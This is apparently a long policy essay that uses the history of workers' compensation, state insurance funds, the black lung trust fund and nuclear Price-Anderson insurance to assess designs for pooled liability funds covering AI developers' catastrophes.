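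Jacob White, a night watchman for the New York Central Railroad, died in an accident at work in 1914, and a state commission awarded compensation to his widow. The railroad challenged that law, arguing before the U.S. Supreme Court in *New York Central R. Co. v. White* (1917) that making it pay regardless of fault took its property without due process of law.

The Court rejected that argument and considered the worker's losses as well as the employer's. It held that nobody had a right to keep the old rules unchanged, and that a state could set them aside, at least if it provided a reasonably just substitute. The worker lost the chance of higher damages but became "sure of a definite and easily ascertained compensation", the Court wrote in its opinion, which FindLaw reproduces. The Court did not approve every possible payment schedule. Neither side had claimed that New York's payments were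 unreasonable, and the Court left the question of payments that were too small or too burdensome until a case raised it.

*White* is therefore a weak precedent for a law that only caps damages. The Court upheld a cap that came with guaranteed payments to people who would often have received nothing, and it left open whether a state could take away the right to sue without offering anything instead.

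Employers in New York had to prove their solvency by insuring with a state fund, insuring with a private or mutual insurer, or satisfying the commission that they could pay by themselves. The railroad chose the third option and deposited $300,000 in securities and $30,000 in cash, which together were less than 1% of its annual payroll of about $50 million. The Court found it reasonable to require such security.

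An employer was protected from lawsuits only if it had arranged security for paying injured workers. If it had not, its injured workers could choose to sue for full damages, and the employer could not use any of the three defenses. It also had to pay a penalty equal to the premium it had avoided. A law for AI developers could similarly limit lawsuits only against developers that had proved they could pay.

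Requiring employers to insure or self-insure did not guarantee payment, because insurers and self-insured employers can also fail. Some states, including Washington, required employers to insure through a state fund instead.

### Who paid for the higher benefits

Employers made the payments, but many workers paid for the benefits through lower wages. Fishback and Kantor tested this using wages in three dangerous industries before and after the laws took effect. They used average hourly pay for ten coal-mining jobs in 23 states, similar data for lumber, and union pay scales for building workers in 77 cities. They compared pay across states and years with different expected accident benefits, adjusting for changes in product prices and other influences on pay.

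Hourly pay fell by about 1.7 cents in coal mining and by 0.7–1.0 cents in lumber for every extra cent of expected accident benefits. One cent of benefits cost the employer about 1.67 cents in insurance premiums, so coal companies appear to have passed the whole cost on to workers. Pay in the unionized building trades did not fall.

Unions may explain this difference. In one version of the coal estimate, miners in a state with no union members lost 2.7 cents for each cent of benefits, while miners in a fully unionized state lost 0.4 cents. But the gap disappeared when a different form of the equation was used on the full data, so the effect of unions in coal is uncertain. About 90% of American workers did not belong to a union, so if coal and lumber were typical, most workers paid for at least part of their own compensation.

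Workers could still gain from this exchange, because accident insurance was hard for them to buy. Insurers could not tell careful workers from careless ones, so they charged high prices and limited coverage. Aetna would insure a doctor for up to $10,000 against accidental death but some coal miners for only $250. In a survey of about 7,500 working-class households from 1917 to 1919, families in states with higher accident benefits saved less, which suggests that families had been saving for accidents they could not insure against.

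The victims of an AI disaster might have no such relationship with the developer. A developer could raise its prices to cover its payments into a pool, but its customers would bear that cost, and many of the victims would not be customers.

### Whether accidents fell

Reformers expected the laws to make work safer. The laws raised what an employer paid for an average death from about half a year's pay to between two and eight years' pay, which gave employers more reason to prevent deaths. But workers who knew they would be compensated after an accident had less reason to avoid one, a problem called moral hazard. Legislatures limited benefits to two-thirds of wages partly for this reason.

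Studies of the early laws have found different effects in different industries. Fishback and Kantor describe a 1976 study by Chelius that used death certificates from 26 states between 1900 and 1940. Chelius counted deaths from machinery other than motor vehicles because 87% of them happened at work. After controlling for safety regulations, Chelius found that the death rate fell when states adopted workers' compensation. In 1992, Buffum added more control variables to the same data. In some versions of this analysis, the effect was smaller and Buffum could not rule out that the laws had made no difference.

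In coal mining, deaths rose. Fishback studied the 23 leading coal states from 1903 to 1930, controlling for coal prices, mining regulations, cutting machines, strikes and days the mines were open. Workers' compensation was associated with a 28% higher rate of fatal accidents. Laws that only weakened employers' defenses were associated with a 20% higher rate, or one additional death a year for every 965 full-time miners. Buffum found increases of 19% and 25% in a separate sample.

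Fishback and Kantor attribute the difference between factories and mines to the cost of preventing accidents. A factory owner could put guards over moving blades, and a foreman could check on 60 men in two hours. Checking on as many men in a mine might take a whole day, and the roof could become dangerous after the supervisor had left. Miners were paid by the ton, so a miner who loaded another car before propping the roof earned more, and he now had better compensation if the roof fell. Paying for the additional accidents cost the company less than hiring enough supervisors to prevent them.

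A review of their book, Social History Portal's *Origins of Workers' Compensation*, doubts part of this account. Observers at the time blamed bad mining practices that began in the First World War for many of the roof falls of the 1920s, and new machinery also made mining more dangerous. Both happened after most coal states had adopted the laws, so they could explain some of the 28%. More complete reporting could also explain part of the rise in coal mining deaths. The reviewer accepts that railroads became safer when employers' liability increased, but notes that train crews were notoriously hard to supervise. Railroads improved their supervision with surprise checks and invested in better signals.

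Later evidence is more favorable. Viscusi and Moore (1989), in *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation*, combined a 1982 national household survey with federal data on deaths at work. They estimated that the rate of fatal accidents would be over 20% higher without workers' compensation, because the safety incentives from insurance premiums outweighed moral hazard. Their estimate describes a mature system and does not compare states before and after a new law. Most modern studies find that nonfatal injuries rise with benefits, although some of that increase may come from workers reporting injuries they once would not have reported.

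### How premiums rewarded safety

Employers' incentive to be careful depended on experience rating, in which an insurer raises or lowers an employer's premium according to its past accidents. Without it, insured employers would have had little financial reason to prevent accidents, like the insured AI developer in the earlier example whose premium stayed the same whatever it did.

Early insurers set a basic rate for each industry from its accident record and adjusted it for how generous a state's benefits were. They then changed each firm's rate after inspections and, less accurately, according to its own accidents. Mine insurers gave lower premiums to safer mines, and Virginia's Stonega company, Hurd's employer, responded with first-aid teams and more safety training. But the increase in coal deaths suggests that lower premiums had limited effect on hazards that were expensive to control.

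Experience rating also works better for frequent accidents than for rare ones. Fishback and Kantor estimate that about 2 in every 1,000 manufacturing workers died in accidents each year, so a factory with 50 workers would expect one death in ten years. Its insurer could learn very little about how dangerous the factory was from a decade without a death. But about 120 in every 1,000 workers had an injury that kept them off work beyond the waiting period, or roughly six a year in the same factory, and an insurer could learn something from those.

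Frontier AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes, so an insurer or pool would have to inspect their precautions, or base its charges on minor incidents if those turned out to predict major ones.

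## Washington State's compulsory fund

From October 1, 1911, employers in Washington State's dangerous industries had to pay into a single state fund and could not choose a private insurer instead. An injured worker normally claimed from the fund, not the employer. This scheme is the closest of the older collective schemes to a pool of AI developers because firms had to join, they contributed before any accident happened, and the firms in each industry had to cover any shortfall in that industry's money.

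Since 1884, Germany had required firms in the same or similar trades to join insurance associations, which the members ran themselves. By 1906 it had 114 associations covering 5.4 million establishments and 19.2 million workers. They averaged about 47,000 establishments each, enough to spread the cost of one bad accident very thinly. Washington also grouped employers by industry, but at least one of its groups had a single member.

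Deibert's *Washington State's 1911 Workmen's Compensation Act* describes how lumber companies, mining companies and unions backed the compulsory fund, while insurers, chambers of commerce and metal trades employers opposed it. A rival bill would have let each employer choose between the state fund and a private insurer. Small employers in the cities favored the bill, but unions and large companies lobbied against it, and it failed. If it had passed, the safest firms might have left for cheaper private cover, leaving the fund to insure the more dangerous ones.

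### Forty-seven classes

The Washington State Legislature's *Relating to Compensation of Injured Workmen* (1911) set each employer's contribution as a share of its payroll, with higher rates for more dangerous work.

| Work | Contribution as a share of payroll |
|---|---|
| Printing, textiles | 1.5% |
| Logging, sawmills | 2.5% |
| Coal mining | 3% |
| Running a railroad, making fireworks | 5% |
| Putting up steel-framed buildings | 8% |
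| Powder works, which made explosives | 10% |

Employers paid a quarter of a year's contribution in advance and then a twelfth of the annual amount each month from January 1912. A class of employers with enough money already in its account could skip a month.

The classes were numbered up to 47, and the state kept a separate account for each. No class had to pay for another's accidents, so sawmills did not pay for explosions in powder works. If a class's accidents cost more than its members had paid in, those members had to cover the deficit the following February, in proportion to what each had paid during the year.

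Suppose three firms in a class had paid $6,000, $3,000 and $1,000, and the class was $5,000 short. They would owe another $3,000, $1,500 and $500, even if all the accidents had happened at the smallest firm. If the largest firm had gone bankrupt, either the other two would also have had to pay its $3,000 or the class would have stayed in deficit. The act had no rule for this case.

A widow received $20 a month for life or until she remarried, plus $5 for each child under 16, up to $35 a month in total. After each death the state treasurer set aside the estimated value of the pension, up to $4,000. If a widow outlived that money, the fund covered the rest of her pension. The $4,000 limit also applied to any lump sum a family took instead of a pension.

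The act also protected workers whose employers had not paid their contributions. If an employer ignored a demand for payment, its injured workers could sue, and the employer could not use the fellow-servant or assumption-of-risk defenses. If a worker collected less from the lawsuit than the fund would have paid, the fund paid the difference. A worker who did not want to sue could take the normal compensation and leave the state to pursue the employer.

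The state paid the fund's administrative costs but did not promise taxpayers' money for compensation, which employers had to cover. If the fund ran out, the injured worker's employer had to pay and could deduct the amount from its later contributions. If the employer did not pay, the worker had to wait until the fund had money again.

Since careful and careless firms in the same trade started at the same rate, lawmakers added two charges aimed at individual employers. The department that ran the fund could raise a firm's rate if poor management made it unusually dangerous. An employer whose worker was hurt because a legally required safeguard was missing also had to pay the fund an extra 50% of the compensation, or $2,000 for a death valued at $4,000. Unlike a higher rate, this charge depended on a specific failure that an inspector could check, so it could work even in a trade with few accidents.

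The three commissioners who managed the fund also decided the claims. One of them told investigators for the American Federation of Labor and National Civic Federation's *Workmen's Compensation* (1914) that there was a tendency to settle with injured men before they had fully recovered, to stop paying them. The commissioner thought the people deciding claims should be as far as possible from the people guarding the fund. The conflict would be sharper in a pool that AI developers managed themselves, because the people deciding claims would answer to the firms that had to pay the claims.

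### The fire at Chehalis

Powder works paid the highest rate in the state and shared Class 46 only with fireworks makers. On November 1, 1911, a month after the fund began, a fire broke out at the Imperial Powder Company in Chehalis, in a room where young women packed explosive powder into boxes. According to The Chronicle's *Eight Chehalis Girls Were Killed in a Flash Fire at Explosives Factory*, an electrician saw a blue flame near a paraffin tank and shouted a warning, but hundreds of pounds of loose powder covered the floor. Eight workers died, two of them 14 years old and the oldest 20.

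An inquest jury of local businessmen and bankers met the next day for 30 minutes and cleared the company of all blame. Townspeople said that workers and even supervisors often smoked near the powder. A survivor testified that the others would have lived if they had not gone back for their coats. Under the old law, the company could have used that testimony to claim contributory negligence.

The state approved all eight claims within seven weeks. A newspaper report from that December, *State Industrial Insurance Commission Allows Claims*, lists the awards. In seven cases the victim's relatives received $20 a month, payable under the act until the date she would have turned 21. The only married victim left a son, who received $10 a month until he turned 16. The fund also paid $75 for each burial.

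Neither newspaper account gives figures for how much Class 46 held on the day of the fire or what the other powder makers had to pay afterward. The most likely source is the Washington State Industrial Insurance Department's *1912 Industrial Insurance Report* (1912), which covers the fund's first year.

Judging by the victims' ages, all the pensions and burials awarded would have cost at most about $10,900. The class had collected no more than a quarter of a year's contributions by then, or 2.5% of a year's wages at a powder works. To cover $10,900 from that money, the powder firms would have needed a combined payroll of about $436,000 a year, or roughly 570 workers at the national average wage. The first year's payments needed only about $2,400 in cash, which a full year's contributions from firms with around 30 workers between them would have covered.

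A small class could probably have kept up with the monthly payments, but it would have struggled to set aside the full value of eight pensions at once, as the act required. The fire had also destroyed the plant, reducing the payroll on which Imperial could contribute. Any deficit would have fallen mainly on its competitors, who could not control how much powder lay on Imperial's floor.

*100 years later, ‘The Girls’ will be honored in Chehalis*, an article on the labor news site The Stand, credits the fire with changing the course of workers' compensation in the state. The fire did not change the contribution rates. In 1915 the Washington State Legislature still charged powder works 10% and fireworks makers 5%, but it gave the department power to merge classes and move money between them, which could help a class too small to pay for its own accidents.

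### Making careful firms pay for careless ones

The Mountain Timber Company, which ran a logging business, a logging railroad and a sawmill, challenged the act in the U.S. Supreme Court. It had a stronger complaint than the New York railroad in the *White* case, which the Court decided on the same day. New York required an employer to compensate its own workers, while Washington made even a company that never had an accident pay for its competitors' injured workers.

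The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the act in *Mountain Timber Co. v. Washington* (1917). It held that a state could collect contributions from every firm in an industry to pay for the injuries the industry causes, provided that compensation was reasonable and the state distributed the cost fairly among the firms. The percentages seemed high to the justices, but they accepted the rates because, after the first payments, each class would pay only what its own losses required.

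The act also made it a crime to deduct contributions from workers' wages. The Court read this narrowly and said employers and workers could still take the contributions into account when agreeing on pay. Employers could therefore pass on some of the cost through lower wages, as coal companies appear to have done in other states.

The ruling would help a government defend a law that made AI developers pay for one another's disasters. But the Court was considering occupations that "frequently and inevitably" injure people, where a state could estimate each industry's losses and correct its rates from experience. An AI developer could argue that nobody can determine its fair share of the losses from an unprecedented catastrophe. Washington also protected employers from lawsuits in return for their contributions. Developers who had to pay into a pool but could still be sued for unlimited damages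 would have a stronger argument that the burden was unfair.

### When the employer and its class were both insolvent

H. C. Campbell had an accident on July 1, 1938, while cutting cordwood for the Hebert Wood Company. The state paid him monthly compensation for about a year. Then the department wrote that the account for his subclass, 50-3, was insolvent and that it could no longer pay him in cash. In August 1939 it sent him a warrant, an order to the state treasurer to pay him $35, stamped "Not Payable—Lack of Funds" across the front. A note on the back directed him to his employer for payment, but his employer was insolvent too.

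The accident fund as a whole had plenty of money. By this time the state had divided industry into 50 classes and about 90 subclasses, and the department treated each subclass as though it had its own fund. In *Campbell v. Department of Labor & Industries* (1940), five of the Washington Supreme Court's nine judges held that there was only one fund and that it had to pay Campbell.

Judge Geraghty, writing for the majority, separated what employers owed from what workers could claim. The class accounts determined how much each group of employers had to contribute, but a different section of the act entitled every injured worker to compensation "out of the accident fund", without mentioning classes. Legislators had also treated the fund as a single pot, and in 1939 had authorized $8.5 million in payments from it. Campbell's warrant was an order to pay from the accident fund, which was solvent,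 so the treasurer had no authority to refuse it. If a class's contributions were too low, the department could raise its rate, merge it with another class or transfer money to it.

Judge Steinert, joined by three other judges, dissented. He argued that the wording and spirit of the act required the state to pay each claim from the account of the worker's own class. Otherwise, he warned, injured workers in solvent classes could lose part of their compensation because the state had spent their classes' money on insolvent classes.

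Steinert's textual argument was strong, because the act still provided that no class was liable for accidents in another. Both sides agreed that this subclass was hopelessly insolvent, so its members were not going to repay what the fund spent on Campbell. Employers in other classes would bear the loss, whatever the accounts showed. But nobody had shown that the fund was about to run out for anyone else, and Steinert did not discuss the power to move money between classes, which legislators had granted 25 years earlier. The majority's reading protected a man who had certainly lost his income, while the harm that worried Steinert would arise only if many classes failed.

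The majority left a constitutional question open. The U.S. Supreme Court had accepted the high percentages in *Mountain Timber* partly because each class would pay only for its own losses. After *Campbell*, some classes could have to pay for other classes' losses. Lawyers for outside parties raised the issue, but the majority declined to decide it because the department had not raised it and those parties were not part of the case.

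Campbell could collect because his insolvent subclass belonged to a much larger fund that included sawmills and railroads. A pool limited to frontier AI developers would be more like subclass 50-3 on its own. If one developer caused a catastrophe and the others could not cover it, victims would not be fully compensated unless a law required other industries to contribute or a government stepped in.

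### A class with one member

On February 18, 1943, a Boeing airplane on a test flight crashed into the Frye & Company meat-packing plant in Seattle. The crash killed the crew and 20 of Frye's workers, and injured 12 more. The fund paid the victims' claims without dispute, but the two companies fought over which class should bear the cost.

The department charged the accident to the class for airplane manufacturers, in which Boeing was the only contributor, so Boeing would have had to cover the full cost through higher contributions. Boeing appealed. Frye, Armour and other meat packers joined the case against it because they would have to share the cost if Boeing won.

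In *Boeing Aircraft Co. v. Department of Labor & Industries* (1945), the Washington Supreme Court ruled for Boeing by six votes to three. The majority relied on the wording of the act, which made each class pay for accidents "occurring in" it, not for accidents that it caused. Frye's workers were meat packers, so the meat-packing class had to pay for them, regardless of the size of the disaster. Since 1929, workers covered by the fund had also been unable to sue any other contributing employer. Boeing therefore paid no damages to Frye's workers and no higher contributions on their account.

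Chief Justice Beals, writing for the three dissenters, thought this was backward. He reasoned that an employer received immunity from lawsuits in return for contributing to the fund, so its contributions should reflect the accidents it caused. By 1943 Washington used experience rating, which Beals warned would do less to prevent accidents if Frye were charged for an accident caused by an airplane it did not control.

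The state charged $4,500 to an employer's record for every death, so the crash would have added $90,000 to Frye's record. An employer's rate could not exceed 160% of the basic rate for its class, so other meat packers would have to pay whatever the limit kept the state from collecting from Frye.

The majority probably read the act correctly, but its rule would work poorly for AI. Most victims of an AI disaster would work for other companies or not work at all, just as Frye's workers did not work for Boeing. If the victims' industries bore the costs, developers would have no reason to prevent harm to outsiders. A pool of developers would have to charge the developer that caused the harm, so someone would have to determine which one did.

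Charging the right firm would not solve the problem of a small class. If the department had won, Boeing's class would have worked like self-insurance, because it had no other members to share the cost. If Boeing had then gone bankrupt, the victims would have depended on the rest of the state fund, as Campbell did.

### The 1947 fund for extraordinary accidents

Two years after the *Boeing* ruling, the Washington State Legislature's *Industrial Insurance* (1947) created a separate "Catastrophe Fund" for accidents that killed at least three workers or left them with the most severe injuries, such as the loss of both eyes or both hands. The employer's class paid the first $9,000 of the cost, apart from medical care, and the fund paid the rest. The state also charged the $9,000 to the employer's record.

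Lawmakers transferred $500,000 from the accident fund, taking a share from each class in proportion to its account balance on April 1, 1947. They kept the old rule that no class was liable for accidents in another, so each class still paid for its own ordinary accidents and shared only the cost of disasters.

At $4,500 per death, the 20 deaths at the Frye plant would have cost $90,000. Under the new arrangement, the meat-packing class would have paid $9,000 and the Catastrophe Fund $81,000. The fund could have paid for about six accidents of that size. It would also have solved much of the problem at Chehalis, where one fire might have cost a small class more than it had collected.

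The arrangement gave employers less reason to prevent the largest accidents. At $4,500 a death, two deaths would use up the $9,000, so further deaths would cost the employer and its class nothing extra. The contributions also did not reflect the risk of a disaster. An industry with a large balance paid more than one with a small balance, even if its accidents never killed more than one person at a time. Under the same act, coal mines and builders paid only the basic rate for their class, whatever their own accident records, although a single mine explosion could kill many people.

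Lawmakers funded the new scheme for only two years. Any unspent money would go back to the classes that had supplied it, and the department's director had to tell each session of the legislature how much was left and what would keep the fund going. The act included no automatic charge to refill the fund if a series of disasters emptied it before then.

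## When the employer or its insurer fails

Washington's injured workers depended on a single public fund. Most other states let employers buy insurance from private companies or pay claims themselves. An insurer or employer can go bankrupt while still owing workers years of benefits, and states have usually responded by making the surviving companies pay.

### Guaranty funds for failed insurers

To sell workers' compensation cover in a state, an insurer must join the state's guaranty fund, which meets the obligations of members that become insolvent. Most states base their rules for these funds on a model law from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the organization of state insurance regulators. Most of the funds collect little money until an insurer fails.

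A guaranty fund takes over an insurer's claims only after a court in the insurer's home state finds the company insolvent and orders its liquidation. Slow payment alone is not enough. The fund pays injured workers their full legal benefits. For most other kinds of insurance, it pays only up to a limit, typically a few hundred thousand dollars.

The fund raises the money by charging the remaining insurers in proportion to the premiums they collected in the state the year before. The model law limits the yearly charge to 2% of those premiums, and some states set a lower limit. If that is not enough, the fund pays what it can and owes the rest until more money comes in.

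The fund also takes over the workers' rights against the failed insurer. The insurer's liquidator must pay policyholders' claims, including the fund's, before those of ordinary creditors. Victims of a bankrupt AI developer would not have this priority over other creditors.

Suppose a failed insurer owes injured workers $600 million, including $120 million due in the first year. If the surviving insurers collect $5 billion a year in premiums, the fund can charge them $100 million, and the other $20 million must wait or come from a loan. If the liquidator eventually recovers 60% of the $600 million, the fund gets back $360 million and the surviving insurers bear the remaining $240 million. They can usually pass that on through higher premiums or deduct it from their state taxes, so employers and taxpayers pay much of it.

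Yearly limits suit workers' compensation because benefits are paid over decades. They would work less well after an AI catastrophe, when many victims would need money at once. A handful of developers would also have to share the cost, whereas guaranty funds spread costs across many insurers. Friedman's proposal, which uses guaranty funds as a model for AI, faces both difficulties.

Guaranty funds also do little to make insurers careful, because they charge each insurer based on its size rather than how recklessly it prices its policies. States instead rely on regulators to inspect insurers' reserves and close weak companies early.

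### Deposits from self-insured employers

An employer that pays its own claims has no insurer behind it, so states usually require it to post security. The security can be cash, investments, a bank's letter of credit or a surety bond, which is a financial company's promise to pay if the employer cannot.

California also has a shared fund, the Self-Insurers' Security Fund, which the legislature set up in 1984. Under the state's Labor Code, private employers that insure themselves must belong to it. When a member stops paying, the state official who licenses self-insurers calls in its deposit and orders the fund to take over its claims. The fund spends the deposit first, charges the other members for any shortfall, and tries to recover the money from the bankrupt employer.

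For many years, each employer had to deposit at least 135% of its estimated future claims and related costs, which left a margin for claims that cost more than expected. Since 2003, the fund has instead arranged joint security for most members, each of which pays a fee that depends partly on its credit rating. Employers with weak credit must still post their own deposits.

This gives the other members much better protection than a guaranty fund gives insurers, because the failed employer has already paid part of the cost of its own failure. But credit ratings measure a company's ability to pay rather than the safety of its workplace, so a rich, careless employer could pay a lower fee than a poor, careful one.

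### New York's group trusts

New York also let employers in similar businesses insure themselves together through a trust, which many joined to save on premiums. Each member had to accept joint and several liability, meaning the state could collect the trust's entire debt from any one member. Suppose ten equal members together owe $20 million. Each would normally pay $2 million, but if four have closed, the other six must pay about $3.3 million each.

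Joint liability should lead members to monitor one another, but many seem not to have known what they had agreed to. In a lawsuit reported by Courthouse News, employers accused their brokers of hiding the joint liability and of placing them in a trust the brokers knew was underfunded. Many employers also left management of the trusts to outside companies. One of these, First Cardinal, administered 14 trusts.

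Employers created one health care trust in 1997, and from 1999 its liabilities exceeded its assets, according to an opinion by the appellate judge McCarthy. New York required a trust's assets to cover at least 90% of its liabilities, but the state's Workers' Compensation Board did not close this one until 2006. By then it had 71 active members and 135 inactive ones (Claims Journal, *More N.Y. Self-Insured Workers' Comp Groups Shutting Down*, 2006). If only the active members had been liable, about a third of the employers would have had to cover claims from all of them. After the board took over the trust, an employer that had left in 2000 was in court against the board, according to an opinion by another judge, Malone.

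By July 2008 the state had closed 14 trusts and had doubts about the finances of 22 more, according to Insurance Journal (2008). Only 29 were considered financially sound, and those 29 covered about half a million workers.

Westfair Online reported that the board first tried to collect from the members that owed money, then from the other members of the same trust. The board billed Precision Carpentry, a small firm north of New York City, $336,000 for its share of one trust's deficit. The owner called the figure a gross overstatement.

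The board also charged employers that had never belonged to the failed trusts. In February 2008 it levied $30 million on all group trusts and individually self-insured employers, according to Friedlander, who runs a workers' compensation business. Several trusts went to court to block the charge. In July the governor signed a law that, according to First Cardinal's president, clearly allowed such charges. PropertyCasualty360's *First Cardinal Trusts Consider Dissolving Operations* (2008) reported that 11 of First Cardinal's 14 trusts then considered dissolving, although none was in immediate financial trouble.

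Their reaction shows a weakness in any shared fund that members can leave. The charge gave the soundest trusts a reason to quit, which would have left the weaker ones to cover the next failure. A pool of AI developers would face the same risk unless membership were compulsory or developers that left remained liable for models they had released as members. New York partly adopted the second solution. Its law bases one charge on an employer's unpaid share of a closed trust's deficit, according to Public.Law's copy of *N.Y. Workers' Compensation Law Section 15-A*.

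### The coal industry's trust fund

Coal miners who breathe in dust for years can develop black lung, an incurable and often fatal disease. Congress created federal benefits for disabled miners in 1969, and in 1977 it set up the Black Lung Disability Trust Fund to move the cost from the government to the coal industry.

The company that most recently employed a miner for at least a year, and can afford to pay, normally owes the benefits. The fund pays if nobody can identify such a company, or if the company cannot or will not pay. It also pays while a company appeals. GAO's *Black Lung Benefits Program* (2026) reports that 40% of approved claims go to appeal. If the company wins, the miner may have to repay the money.

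The fund paid 8,939 beneficiaries in the 2025 fiscal year, while coal companies paid 6,767, according to the Department of Labor's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*. The benefits are small, at $9,523 in 2026 for a miner without dependents, but they do not depend on whether the former employer still exists.

Coal companies finance the fund through a tax of $1.10 on each ton they mine underground and $0.55 on each ton they mine at the surface, up to 4.4% of the price. They pay no tax on coal they export. The rate is the same whether or not a mine controls its dust, so the tax does not reward safety.

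The tax has rarely covered the fund's costs, so the fund has borrowed from the US Treasury almost every year since 1979. In 2008 Congress forgave $6.4 billion of its debt and refinanced the other $6.5 billion, but by September 2024 the fund owed about $6.9 billion again, according to *Black Lung Disability Trust Fund* (2024), a set of federal accounts. In that fiscal year the coal tax raised $243 million, while interest cost $323 million. Without the interest, the fund would have had about $66 million left over.

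Receipts from the tax have fallen since 2008 because companies in the United States mine less coal. The Department of Labor expects that in the 2027 fiscal year, once administrative costs are paid, the tax will cover only 44% of benefits and none of the interest. The government will lend the fund the rest, which a smaller industry seems unlikely ever to repay.

Claims can keep arriving long after a mine has closed. The number of people receiving benefits fell from nearly 57,000 in 2004 to about 22,500 in 2025, but black lung is returning. *Who Pays the Price?* (Perkins, Shelton and Kuhnline, 2026), a report critical of the Trump administration, cites government research that found the disease in about 32% of veteran underground miners in Central Appalachia, the highest rate since 1978. Miners there now cut through more rock to reach thin coal seams, which exposes them to toxic silica dust.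 Some of them will claim benefits from a fund that collects less tax than it did in 2008.

A pool financed by a charge on AI companies' revenue could run into the same problem much faster. Coal declined over decades, but a disaster that frightened away customers could shrink the AI industry just as victims were making their claims.

### Coal companies that posted too little

Coal companies must buy insurance for black lung claims or prove they can pay the claims themselves. Until 2019, the Labor Department usually asked a self-insured company for security worth three to fifteen years of payments on claims it had already lost. The department ignored claims that miners had yet to file, and it treated size as evidence that a company could pay, so most large companies posted fewer years of payments than small ones.

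Three large companies went bankrupt from 2014 onward. GAO's *Black Lung Benefits Program* (2020) found that they had shifted about $865 million in expected benefits to the fund. Eight months earlier, the department had estimated $313–325 million. In testimony that February, GAO compared the liabilities with the security the department had held.

| Company | Security held | Expected benefits shifted to the fund |
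|---|---|---|
| Alpha Natural Resources | $12 million | $494 million |
| Patriot Coal | $15 million | $230 million |
| James River Coal | $0.4 million | $141 million |
| Total | $27.4 million | $865 million |

The security came to about 3% of the total. Most of the fund's debt had other causes and had been building up since the 1970s, and the fund will pay the $865 million over many years. But the companies were supposed to pay for their own miners, and the fund took on the cost when it could not pay its existing debts.

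Low security attracted companies because it was cheap. Suppose a company expects to owe $100 million in benefits, and a surety bond costs 3% of its face value each year. Full security would cost $3 million a year and 10% security $300,000, so with 10% security the company saves $2.7 million a year and the fund bears the risk. A financially weak company saves more because its bonds cost more. A fund that accepts low security therefore attracts the members most likely to need it.

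### Rules on security since 2019

The Department of Labor has changed its approach several times since the bankruptcies. Its rule *Black Lung Benefits Act* (2024), issued at the end of the Biden administration, explains the first attempt and why the department abandoned it.

| Date | Security required from a self-insured coal company |
|---|---|
| Before 2019 | Usually 3–15 years of payments on claims already awarded |
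| From 2019 | A share of all expected benefits, higher for companies with weaker finances |
| January 2025 | 100% of all expected benefits, with one year to reach it |
| Proposed in July 2026 | As little as 10% for companies with the strongest finances, with up to three years to post it |

The department found that the financial scores it introduced in 2019 did not reliably predict which companies would get into trouble. Checking every company's finances each quarter also took a lot of work. GAO (2024) told Congress that the department had halted the reform before proposing a new one. In 2023 the department proposed requiring 120% security from every company, whatever its finances, and later reduced this to 100%.

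Coal companies objected that bonds would cost far more than the department had estimated, but the department said they offered no price quotes. They also argued that they had made business decisions based on the old rules. The department gave them a year to comply but refused to exempt existing arrangements, because those arrangements had left the fund exposed. When the rule was about to take effect, self-insured companies had set aside only 19% of the $630 million they owed, according to *Labor Department Acts to Protect Miners Black Lung Compensation* (2025). That left about $510 million without security.

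The rule may have had little effect. In late 2025, two Democrats in Congress, Bobby Scott and Ilhan Omar, said they had heard that the department was not enforcing it, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOL Ignoring Biden's Black Lung Benefits Rule, Democrats Say* (2025). Scott and Omar (2026) wrote again in March, asking for meaningful answers.

In July 2026 the Department of Labor proposed a replacement, *Black Lung Benefits Act* (2026), and took comments until September 28. The proposal would bring back financial scores. The terms in the table come from *Advocates Urge Labor Department to Reject Rollback of Black Lung Self Insurance Protections* (2026), a press release from the Appalachian Citizens' Law Center, which represents miners and opposes the change. A company insuring itself for the first time would have to post all of its required collateral before it started, with a minimum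 of $400,000.

A reasonable argument for scoring is that full security ties up money or credit that a strong company could use elsewhere. California also requires less security from employers with good credit. But it excludes weak employers from its joint arrangement and can charge hundreds of other employers for a mistake. The coal fund depends on one declining industry, and scores worked poorly when the department used them.

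### Why security has to come early

A scoring system also requires the most money when a company is least able to provide it. If a company posts 10% while it is healthy and its finances then collapse, officials must demand the other 90% when it is running out of cash. That demand could bankrupt the company, so officials may delay it.

Requiring a company to set money aside for benefits before it fails shifts losses from the trust fund to the company's lenders. Suppose a coal company fails with $200 million, owing $100 million in black lung benefits and $300 million to lenders without collateral. If both are paid in proportion to what they are owed, each gets 50 cents on the dollar, and the trust fund must cover the remaining $50 million in benefits. If the company had deposited $100 million of its money in advance, the deposit would pay the benefits in full, and the lenders would share the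 other $100 million at 33 cents on the dollar. Lenders who expected this would charge more to companies with large black lung liabilities, which would give those companies a reason to control dust.

An AI pool could use the same safeguard but would have more trouble setting the amount. An actuary can estimate what a coal company will owe because many of its miners are already sick or have breathed the dust. A developer that has not caused a disaster owes nothing yet, and most developers could not afford a deposit large enough for a $200 billion disaster. A pool would have to settle for a smaller deposit that covered only part of the loss.

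The timing would be easier with AI developers, because they raise money in very large rounds and can most easily afford a deposit just after one. A deposit of 10% of the $81 billion that Anthropic reportedly raised when it went public would have been $8.1 billion, or 27 times the insurance cover that OpenAI reportedly has. A pool that waited until a developer was in financial trouble would be competing with the developer's computing suppliers for the same money.

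## Nuclear power's shared insurance

If a nuclear reactor in the United States caused more damage than its insurance could cover, the owners of every other large reactor would have to help pay. The Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957, has required this since 1975. Some proposals for AI copy the act. Like reactor operators, AI developers could cause an enormous loss but have little record from which to estimate it. The act also caps what the industry can owe, which limits what victims can claim.

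### How the industry replaced the government

In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies. Insurers offered far less cover than a severe accident might cost, and companies were reluctant to build reactors without more cover. The 1957 act required each operator to buy all the insurance the private market would sell, then $60 million. The government promised up to $500 million on top, and nobody owed anything beyond the combined $560 million.

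In Hanson's *Response Sheet* (2021), the chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, approved a draft report to Congress describing how industry coverage gradually replaced the government's. In 1975 Congress added a second layer of coverage, a charge of up to $5 million on every large reactor after an accident. When the 80th large reactor received its license in November 1982, these charges could total $400 million. With $160 million of private insurance, that equaled the $560 million cap, so the government no longer insured accidents at large reactors.

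Congress then raised the charge, and the cap rose with it.

| Year | Private insurance | Maximum charge per reactor | Most the act made available for one accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | $60 million | None | $560 million, including $500 million from the government |
| 1982 | $160 million | $5 million | $560 million |
| 1988 | $200 million | $63 million | $7.3 billion |
| 2004 | $300 million | $95.8 million | About $10 billion |
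| 2025 | $500 million | $158 million | $15.5 billion, or $16.3 billion with a surcharge |

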